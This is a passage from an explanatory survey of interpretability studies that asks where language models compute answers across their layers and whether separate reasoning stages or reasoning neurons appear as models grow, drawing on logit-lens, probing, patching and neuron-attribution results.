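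For sums with larger numbers, the correct result appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became much more probable in the last layer. When the numbers and their sum were all below 100, the correct result appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top candidate around layers 32 to 34. How deep the answer appears therefore depends on how hard the problem is, even within one model and one type of task.

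Baeumel and colleagues also found a difference between two models that might support Ng. In GPT-NeoX-20B, attention brought the numbers to the last position and the feed-forward networks combined them. They found no such division in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But GPT-2 XL couldn't do the sums, so it may have had no working method to divide. The two models also had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether size is the reason.

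### When an answer becomes readable

The logit lens can miss an answer that isn't yet in the form of words, as in the early layers of Llama 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a separate translation for each layer, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Factual information often shows up in much earlier layers with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

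In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found that probes could identify the sum of an addition problem in Llama 3 8B several layers before the logit lens ranked it first. The probes were trained to tell apart sums that differed by as little as 1, such as 503 and 504, and were almost perfect from layer 19 onwards. The logit lens first ranked the correct sum at the top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

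*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, on adding three ten-digit numbers. Up to layer 23, neither probes nor the logit lens could identify the next digit of the sum. At layer 24, probes reached high accuracy, while the logit lens found almost nothing until layer 30. For about six layers, the hidden state contained the digit in a form that the model could not yet output.

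Such a delay could explain much of the apparent conflict over arithmetic. In Yan's experiment, the probes improved sharply around layers 16 to 19. This range is close to layers 15 and 18, whose removal damaged calculation in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods suggest that the sum forms near the middle of the model, and only the logit lens places it near the end.

The patching experiments by Baeumel and colleagues support this explanation. The researchers ran the model on 78 + 62 but replaced one layer's attention output at the last token with the output from 78 − 62. Doing this at layer 14 lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. But in early decoding, the plus sign didn't reliably appear until layer 37. Some information about the operation had therefore reached the last position long before it showed up in early decoding.

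The sudden improvement at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B may only mark the point where attention moved the digit to the last token, as in Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments. Wen and colleagues found that information about carried digits increased most sharply in the outputs of attention, which would fit this explanation. An answer may therefore exist at one layer, reach the last token at another, and become readable as a word at a third.

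### Two steps in order

Some tasks, like the question about webs, have a hidden step. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model saw five examples and then had to turn "fast" into "Slow" by finding the opposite and capitalising it. The hidden step is the lower-case word "slow".

Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the examples at a chosen layer and all later ones. If they started at an early enough layer, the model couldn't learn the task. If they started somewhat later, it often completed only one of the two steps, for instance answering "slow". If they started later still, it gave the full answer. The model had evidently learned the two parts of the task from the examples at different layers.

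The logit lens showed the model carrying out the task in a similar order. The intermediate answer was most prominent in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. Because the lens tends to detect results late, the model may have computed both answers in earlier layers than these readouts suggest.

In Ng's terms, finding an opposite could be reasoning and capitalising it could be decoding. But other tasks had a different order of steps, such as picking an adjective from a list and then finding its opposite. If the first step always happens in earlier layers, as Yang and colleagues report, the same operation happens at different depths depending on its place in the task. The layers would then follow the order of the steps, and no kind of reasoning would have a fixed place.

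### Where the boundaries fall

The table shows where the studies located mathematics, arithmetic or inference.

| Model | Source | What they located | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nepal and colleagues | Layers critical for mathematics | 15 and 18 of 32 | 47% and 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nepal and colleagues | Layer critical for mathematics | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fartale and colleagues | Inference | 17–27 of 28 | 61–96% |
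| Llama 3 8B | Yan | Sum, by probe | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yan | Sum, by logit lens | 23–31 of 32 | 72–97% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wen and colleagues | Digit, by probe | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wen and colleagues | Digit, by logit lens | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Baeumel and colleagues | Small sums, by logit lens | 26 of 44 | 59% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Baeumel and colleagues | Large sums, by logit lens | 35–40 of 44 | 80–91% |

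Changing the method moves the layers identified as critical by up to 12 in Llama 3 8B, and changing the size of the numbers moves them by at least 9 in GPT-NeoX-20B. With the same method and problems, the critical layers are near the middle of Llama but well past the middle of Qwen, although the two models are almost the same size. Lad and colleagues warn that their boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. So a claim that reasoning occupies a particular range of layers holds at most for one model, task and method.

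The difference between the middle layers and those at either end of the stack is much more reliable. Researchers find it when they delete layers, swap them, probe them or measure the synergy of their attention heads. Layer deletion shows the difference even in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, so it can't be what appears at Ng's critical size. The way models use their layers may still change as they grow.

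It is less certain that "reasoning" is the right name for what the middle layers do. They help with arithmetic, but they also represent patterns such as ABBA and contain synergistic attention heads when a model corrects grammar. Lad and colleagues' probe for word senses did best in the middle layers, but it only classified whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences.

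## What changes across the layers as models get larger?

Researchers have to apply the same method to models of several sizes to find out how size affects the layers. If Ng is right, some measure of how work is divided among the layers should change sharply between one size and the next.

### Effective depth

A model's effective depth is the number of layers that do substantial new computation rather than make small refinements. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for the point where new computation gives way to refinement. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems.

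They compared what each layer adds with the hidden state it adds to. The relative size of the addition dropped sharply around the middle of the model and grew again only in the last few layers. Also around the middle, the layers switched from mostly erasing parts of the hidden state (negative cosine similarity) to mostly strengthening what was already there (positive cosine similarity).

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers and measured how much later layers changed, using the same measure that Zhang and colleagues later applied. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction for the current token but barely affected how the model processed later tokens. The second half therefore matters for choosing the next word but produces few intermediate results that the model reuses.

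The same divide appeared in the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters. If the divide requires a minimum size, that size is below 8 billion. But effective depth measures only where refinement begins, and both reading and reasoning come before that point, so models could start to separate reading from reasoning at 20 billion parameters without any change in effective depth.

Qwen3 32B behaved differently from the other models. It used all its layers, and its early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens. It began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. This looks more like a reading stage followed by a reasoning stage than anything in the smaller Qwen3 models (8B and 14B). But the two larger Llama models showed no such change, so it is probably specific to this model.

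*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also reports a weak second half in models trained on protein sequences. The pattern became more pronounced with size in several model families, but not in ProGen3.

### The same computation over more layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it could do what a shallower model does in smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's hidden state from the small one's, and measured the error:

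|large model's state − predicted state| / |large model's state|

That makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Had the large model done something new in its extra layers, those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

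That comparison covered only one pair of models, but Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found the same diagonal with a different method. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of these ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared six with layer 40 of the Gemma model, but none with layer 10 of the Llama model. The diagonal was statistically significant for every pair of models.

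This is some evidence against the idea that small models mix functions across all their layers. If every layer of a small model did a bit of everything, no particular layer should match the middle of a large model best. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a hidden state contains much more than reasoning. If models of all sizes processed grammar and topic in the same order, both methods would give a diagonal even if only the large models had a separate place for reasoning.

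### A stable share

Csordás and colleagues identified the start of refinement mostly from graphs. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned it into a number in three ways:

- The layer where the cosine similarity changes from negative to positive.
- The layer where the difference between the logit lens readout and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
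- The first layer where the five most probable words in the readout overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 20 is the twenty-first of 28, or 75% of the way through the model.

| Parameters | Layers | Sign change | Half of maximum difference | Top-five overlap |
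|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

The number of effective layers more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but their share of all layers barely changes on the first measure. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. This is evidence against a threshold between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, at least for the point where refinement begins.

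The overlap column looks like a threshold, since it rises by ten percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and then stays level. But the rise amounts to three layers, and in the base models most of it comes between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. On the second measure, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of 20 on everyday language questions, 1 on school mathematics and 24 on competition mathematics.

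The measures also give different results for how the final part grows. After the sign change, 7, 7, 15 and 17 layers remain in the four models, so refinement takes up more layers in deeper models. After the overlap point, 4, 1, 2 and 3 remain. The second pattern fits Ng's impression that turning the internal state back into text takes a fixed number of layers, although Ng put it at about 15.

Harder problems did not increase effective depth. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the sign change came at layer 43 for everyday language, 46 for school mathematics and 43 for competition mathematics. Training on long written reasoning did not increase effective depth either. In DeepSeek's versions of all four models, which were trained this way, the sign change on school mathematics came two to four layers earlier than in the instruction-tuned versions. DeepSeek's versions seem to reason better because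 they write more steps, rather than because they do more in each pass.

All these models were already trained, so differences in their training may affect the comparison. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models of increasing size from scratch, with a separately tuned recipe for each design. Using another version of the logit lens measure, they found that effective depth rose with training compute in every design. With the same number of layers and the same compute, effective depth was 20 for an ordinary transformer and 24 for a version that rescales the hidden state between blocks and adds an earlier state back in. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues note that the measure can't detect unused layers in the middle of a model.

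### Smaller steps in deeper models

If a deeper model does the same work in more layers, each layer should do less. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by a large angle, close to 90° in the 410-million-parameter model, that was similar across models of different depths. The middle layers turned it much less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

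Liu and colleagues consider three explanations. The middle layers could build increasingly abstract results on top of one another, follow a smooth path in small steps, or make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel out. They favour the last. Steps in neighbouring layers pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which doesn't suggest a smooth path. If ℓ layers make independent errors of equal size, the average of their estimates has a squared error of

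(squared error of one layer) / ℓ

In data from about 200 models trained by Google DeepMind, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, and exact inverse proportion would give 1. The decline was smooth, but a sudden change that affected only a few difficult tokens might not show up in an average over ordinary text.

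Averaging would be a problem for Ng at any size, because layers that make similar estimates don't carry out successive steps of reasoning. Newer evidence suggests that the layers do depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much of the computation appears only when neighbouring layers act together. If *g* is what the later of two layers adds, *h* the hidden state before both layers and *h*′ the state after the earlier one, the measure is

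|*g*(*h*′) − *g*(*h*)| / |*g*(*h*′)|

Suppose the hidden state is the number 1. The earlier layer adds 2, and the later layer doubles its input. The later layer receives 3, so it adds 3. Without the earlier layer, it would add only 1, so the measure is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. If the later layer always added 3, the measure would be 0. For larger groups of layers, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. The result can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

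| Pythia model | Layers | Groups of two | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 24 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 0.54 | 1.40 |

Before training, the values for groups of six were between 0.02 and 0.06, so the models learned this dependence. The dependence also affects their predictions. In the largest model, removing the joint contribution of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector of the same length only doubled it.

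Neither column rises or falls steadily with the number of parameters. The values for groups of two do follow the number of layers, and are highest in the model with 16 layers and lowest in the two with 32, as one would expect if deeper models take smaller steps. Nothing in the table suggests that joint computation begins at some size between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. But the measurements come from Wikipedia text, so they provide little evidence about reasoning in particular.

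### Easy and hard family puzzles

The clearest sign of a difference between small and large models comes from a task with a controlled number of reasoning steps. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families. A story might say that Anna has a son, Tom, and that Tom has a sister, Eve, then end with "Therefore, Eve is Anna's", which the model has to complete with "daughter". The stories required 2 to 10 such family links, and every answer was a single token.

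In all the models, from 117 million to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens showed family words from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This partly contradicts Hu and colleagues. Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed the effect because it averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely.

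The difference appears somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. This could be a threshold, but the smaller models did badly on all the stories, and a model that can't solve either kind is unlikely to solve the easy ones in earlier layers than the hard ones.

Evidence from fine-tuning also weakens the case for a critical size. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 stories, and all of them learned the task. When fine-tuning updated every weight, the models, especially the larger ones, found answers to easy stories in earlier layers than answers to hard stories. Small models can therefore acquire this pattern through further training.

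In developing the pattern, the models lost their general language ability entirely. Lighter fine-tuning, restricted to attention, preserved that ability but didn't produce the pattern. Curth and colleagues think that general language processing limits which layers are available for reasoning. That is close to Ng's idea of entangled functions, and it could be a matter of degree. The pattern isn't necessary for solving the puzzles, though, since the lightly tuned models also solved them, including chains longer than any in their training.

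### Two Llama models

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compares Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers). It reports two features that appear to be new in the larger model.

Bogdan gave the models very short texts and trained probes on each layer's activations. Some texts named one object, such as "An apple", and the probe predicted properties such as whether it was edible. Others named two things, and the probe predicted whether they were related, how likely an object was to be found in a scene, or whether an animal would eat a food. The hardest were analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", which the probe had to distinguish from invalid versions with the last two nouns swapped. Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the short texts and tested whether the final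 hidden state still held the information.

In the small model, probes for single objects did best at layers 2 to 7, those for pairs at layers 8 to 12 and those for analogies at layers 10 to 15. The ordered pattern found in BERT therefore extends to more abstract relations. In the large model, probes for pairs and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33.

The second peak lies at 31% to 41% of the large model's depth, close to the small model's only peak for pairs (29% to 43%), so the early peak is the new one. The early peak doesn't fit Ng's account especially well, because a model with neatly separated stages should be less likely to represent the same relation prominently in two places.

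The other feature is that, in the second half of the large model, the information in the attention outputs alternated between easier and harder to read from one layer to the next. To measure this, Bogdan correlated the change in accuracy from each layer to the next with the change that followed. A negative correlation means that rises tend to follow falls. The correlation was −0.33 in the large model and −0.41 in the small one, so both models alternated.

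Random error alone would produce such a result. If the accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ contain independent errors with variance σ², the changes *a*₂ − *a*₁ and *a*₃ − *a*₂ both include the error in *a*₂, but with opposite signs. Their covariance is −σ² and each has variance 2σ², so their correlation is −½.

The models differed in how consistently the same layers were high or low across experiments. The average correlation between experiments was 0.31 in the large model and 0.06 in the small one. Independent errors would give a correlation of about 0, so the alternation in the large model seems real. Bogdan interprets it as coordination between adjacent layers that emerges with scale.

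The main reason for caution is that only two sizes were compared, one about 23 times the other, so a gradual increase is as possible as a jump. Three of the seven experiments also reused earlier material with filler added, so their errors may not be independent. The probes worked better on hard tasks in the large model, and noisier results could hide a regular alternation in the small one. The large model had also been trained to follow instructions and the small one had not, although Csordás and colleagues found that such training made little difference to how layers affect one another in Llama 3.1 70B.

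### A circuit for syllogisms

An older study compared models closer in size. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave models prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with different letters each time. A model succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B.

Using patching, they traced how the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 solves this:

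1. Some attention heads copy the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B.
2. Induction heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that B has occurred twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress B.
4. Heads in later layers carry C to the last position, where it becomes the prediction.

Performance fell when the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with averages, and recovered when they kept these heads and averaged the outputs of all the others instead. The heads were therefore necessary and sufficient for the task with letters.

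Average accuracy on three sets of syllogisms rose more than fivefold from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 345-million-parameter version. The gap between the scores for C and B changed even more, so the rise isn't just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. The smallest model showed a similar suppression pattern, but the flow of information to the last position was reversed.

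Pythia models gave a similar result. Those with 70 million and 160 million parameters had erratic patterns, while those with 410 million and 1 billion had a circuit compatible with GPT-2's. Even with this circuit, the 1-billion-parameter model was only 30% accurate with letters, compared with 99% for the 410-million-parameter model.

So a reasoning circuit becomes stable between roughly 120 and 410 million parameters, far below the sizes Ng had in mind. The experiments can't show how sudden the change is, because Kim and colleagues tested no sizes in between. In both model families, the number of layers also doubles over this range, from 12 to 24.

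Above that size, the trend goes against Ng's proposal. In the larger GPT-2 models, more attention heads contributed, and in more complicated ways. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did worse with letters but better with real words. Kim and colleagues suspect that knowledge of the world interferes more as models grow, which would mean that logic and knowledge become less separate. In the 345-million-parameter version, the circuit was still necessary when the premises were false, as in "all people are blond", but it was no longer sufficient.

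It is also debatable whether the circuit reasons. *Position* (2025) argues that base models can reach valid conclusions as a by-product of predicting plausible text, using induction heads and similar mechanisms. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the circuit as correcting an error rather than applying a rule of logic, as a person might.

Later studies of syllogisms have tested models' answers without tracing circuits. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, found that larger models tend towards modern logic, in which "all A are B" doesn't imply that any A exists. Letting a model write out its reasoning produced this shift more efficiently than adding parameters. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and attributes the large differences in accuracy more to design and training than to size.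 Neither study shows whether the circuit changes again in models with billions of parameters.

### Gradual, abrupt or unchanged

The table sorts the findings by how they change with model size. "Possibly abrupt" means the sizes tested are too far apart, or the measurements too uncertain, to rule out a gradual change.

| Change with size | Finding | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Layers contribute less in the second half | 8–405 billion | Csordás and colleagues |
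| None | Hidden states match at the same relative depth | 1–70 billion | Wolfram and Schein |
| Little | Share of effective layers | 1.5–32 billion | Hu and colleagues |
| No steady trend | Joint computation by neighbouring layers | 410 million–6.9 billion | Kim and Lim |
| Gradual | Each middle layer takes a smaller step | Several Pythia sizes | Liu and colleagues |
| Possibly abrupt | Syllogism circuit becomes stable | Between about 120 and 410 million | Kim and colleagues |
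| Possibly abrupt | Easy problems settle in earlier layers | Between about 3 and 7 billion | Curth and colleagues |
| Possibly abrupt | Double peak and consistent alternation | Between 3 and 70 billion | Bogdan |

The possible jumps occur at different model sizes and involve different properties, so they don't point to one critical size. None of them shows encoding, reasoning and decoding separating into different layers. The measures that come closest to describing stages change least as models get larger, but they mostly describe where refinement begins or how hidden states are ordered. None of these studies measured the boundary between encoding and reasoning at several model sizes, which is the evidence Ng's proposal most needs.

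## Is reasoning carried by separate neurons rather than separate layers?

Encoding and reasoning could share every layer and still use different neurons. Most of the methods described so far would miss this, because skipping or repeating a layer affects all its neurons at once.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate groups of neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether language models develop the same divisions during training that the human brain has. The brain has largely distinct networks for language, for formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, for reasoning about physical objects, and for reasoning about other people's minds.

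A neuron here is a unit inside a feed-forward network, which expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it again. Each number in the longer list is one neuron's activation. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 27,648 neurons each, or about 1.8 million in total.

### Forty-six tasks in matched pairs

Each of the 46 tasks consists of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers.

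| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt | Alternative prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Grace noticed that | Grace noticed those | axis, axes |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = | 130 − 129 = | 3, 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A flashlight shines on charcoal | A flashlight shines on a steel blade | absorbs, reflects |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition | Ali lost the competition | joyful, sad |

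The formal tasks cover arithmetic, equations, logic and short computer programs. The physical tasks cover questions such as whether something will float, melt or fall over, and the social tasks cover beliefs, goals, emotions, relationships and norms.

A model got a pair right only if it preferred the right answer to both prompts, so guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Han and colleagues tested a model on a task only if it got at least 60% of the pairs right, and they kept only the pairs it got right. The models' average accuracy was above 80% in every domain.

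### Finding the neurons that matter

Patching one neuron at a time could show how much each contributes to an answer, but in a model with 1.8 million neurons, this would take 1.8 million runs for every pair.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. The score for a neuron is

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

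The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of the neuron's activation. Suppose the prompts are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which need "are" and "is". Three imaginary neurons might have these values:

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
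| B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Neuron A scores highest because it both distinguishes plural from singular and affects the verb. Neuron B distinguishes them best but hardly affects the verb, while neuron C affects the verb strongly but responds almost equally to both prompts. The score is approximate because it assumes the gradient stays the same as the activation changes.

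### Overlap between tasks

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

If two sets of 1,000 neurons have 229 in common, they contain 1,771 distinct neurons, so the overlap is 229/1,771, or 12.9%. If they have 58 in common, the overlap is 58/1,942, or 3.0%. So two tasks in the same domain share just under a quarter of their most important neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets would share 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate.

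Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could produce some of this pattern. To check, Han and colleagues had a program sort the tasks into four groups, once by neuron overlap and once by prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Domain still had an effect on overlap after they controlled statistically for prompt similarity, but the effect was weakest when they used the sentence-meaning measure, so similar meanings may explain part of it.

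### Replacing the important neurons

The researchers then tested whether the selected neurons affect other tasks. For example, they might take the top neurons for addition, run the model on a question about a computer program, and replace those neurons' activations with the ones from an alternative version of the question. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, the model should often switch to the wrong answer.

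Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
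| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Some of its tasks are also the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant.

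The size of the losses also depends on the method, because activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, substituting those activations cut accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while replacing the same neurons' activations with averages cut it by 8.0 points and setting them to zero cut it by 6.2. The top 0.1% of neurons therefore don't contain all of the model's formal reasoning, but in every domain and with every method, the loss was larger within the domain than outside it.

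The separation is also strongest among the most important neurons. Same-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons, 4.3 times for the top 0.1%, 2.1 times for the top 1% and 1.4 times for the top 5%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the decline. But replacing the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B cut accuracy by 43.0 points in the same domain and still cut it by 16.6 points in other domains. Whether a model's functions count as separate therefore depends partly on how many neurons one includes.

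### The same layers but different neurons

The most important neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, but each domain mostly uses different neurons there. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers.

So these models use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning, but those neurons share layers with each other and with many language neurons. This could explain why researchers who skip layers disagree about where reasoning happens, since skipping any layer in this range removes neurons for several functions.

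The result also affects how to interpret Ng's experiments. Ng's two tests, on mathematics and emotions, correspond roughly to formal and social reasoning, and Ng saw a block that improved scores on both as a sign of general circuits for thinking. In the models Han and colleagues studied, such a block could instead contain two separate groups of neurons, one for each test.

Han and colleagues suggest that the early language neurons parse the input and that reasoning neurons in later layers work on the result, which would fit Ng's order of encoding before reasoning. However, they scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, which could produce some of the same pattern. The prompts "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" both end with an equals sign. As in Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, this leaves out any work that earlier layers do at other positions, such as those of the numbers.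 But in some of the language tasks, the word that changes comes just before the answer, as with "that" and "those", so neurons in the first layers can respond to the difference immediately. Scoring neurons at every position would show whether reasoning begins later than language processing.

One example suggests that writing and reasoning can fail separately. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's sentences were mostly ungrammatical but the physics was correct. It wrote grammatically but drew the wrong conclusions when they instead zeroed the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons. This is close to the separation between reasoning and decoding that Ng describes, although it is only one example from one model.

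### What the comparison with GPT-2 can show

Han and colleagues ran the same overlap analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The model got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts, so it could get only one of them right.

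| Model | Parameters | Overlap ratio | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.124 billion | 2.7 | — |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 32 billion | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Both ratios compare tasks in the same domain with tasks in different domains. GPT-2's overlap ratio depends mostly on the language tasks. Without them it fell to 1.57, at the edge of statistical significance, so GPT-2 separates language from the other domains but barely separates the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Removing the language tasks would lower the ratio in the large models too, because language is their most distinct domain. The domain averages imply a drop from 4.3 to about 3.0, which would still be a clear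 separation.

We would expect this pattern if kinds of reasoning became separate above a critical size. But the next smallest model is nearly 200 times as large as GPT-2, so the comparison can't locate such a size or rule out a gradual change. The larger models show no clear trend either. The overlap ratio falls from 4.8 to 4.1 between the two Qwen2.5 models and rises from 3.5 to 4.3 between the two Mistral models.

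GPT-2 also differs from the large models in ability and training, not only in size. It can't do the reasoning tasks, so it may have no reasoning to divide. Attribution patching will rank its neurons anyway, and some will always be in the top 0.1%. Even the separation of language is therefore hard to interpret, since the neurons selected for the other tasks don't solve them. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control, to show that the tasks alone don't create the pattern, and they attribute the difference to ability rather than size. The large models had also learned to follow instructions, which GPT-2 had not.

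GPT-2's overlap figures for individual pairs of tasks are also very coarse, because the model has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons and its top 0.1% contains about 37. Two tasks that share just one of these neurons have an overlap of 1/73, or 1.4%. Han and colleagues report that the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap, relative to the spread of the individual values, was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models. Coarser values have a larger spread, which could account for part of the gap between the models.

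### Language and reasoning units below 24 billion parameters

Earlier studies used other methods to cover part of the range that Han and colleagues left out. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit in this study is one number in the hidden state after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron.

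They then set the top 1% of these units to zero. Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". When the researchers zeroed the same number of random units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Zeroing the language units lowered language scores in all ten models tested, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to Llama 2 13B.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for mathematical reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social reasoning in only four. They looked for mathematical units by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing responses to stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Size doesn't explain which models had specialised units. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had mathematical units, but the larger Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear sign of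 them. The researchers noted that models with around 70 billion parameters might be more specialised.

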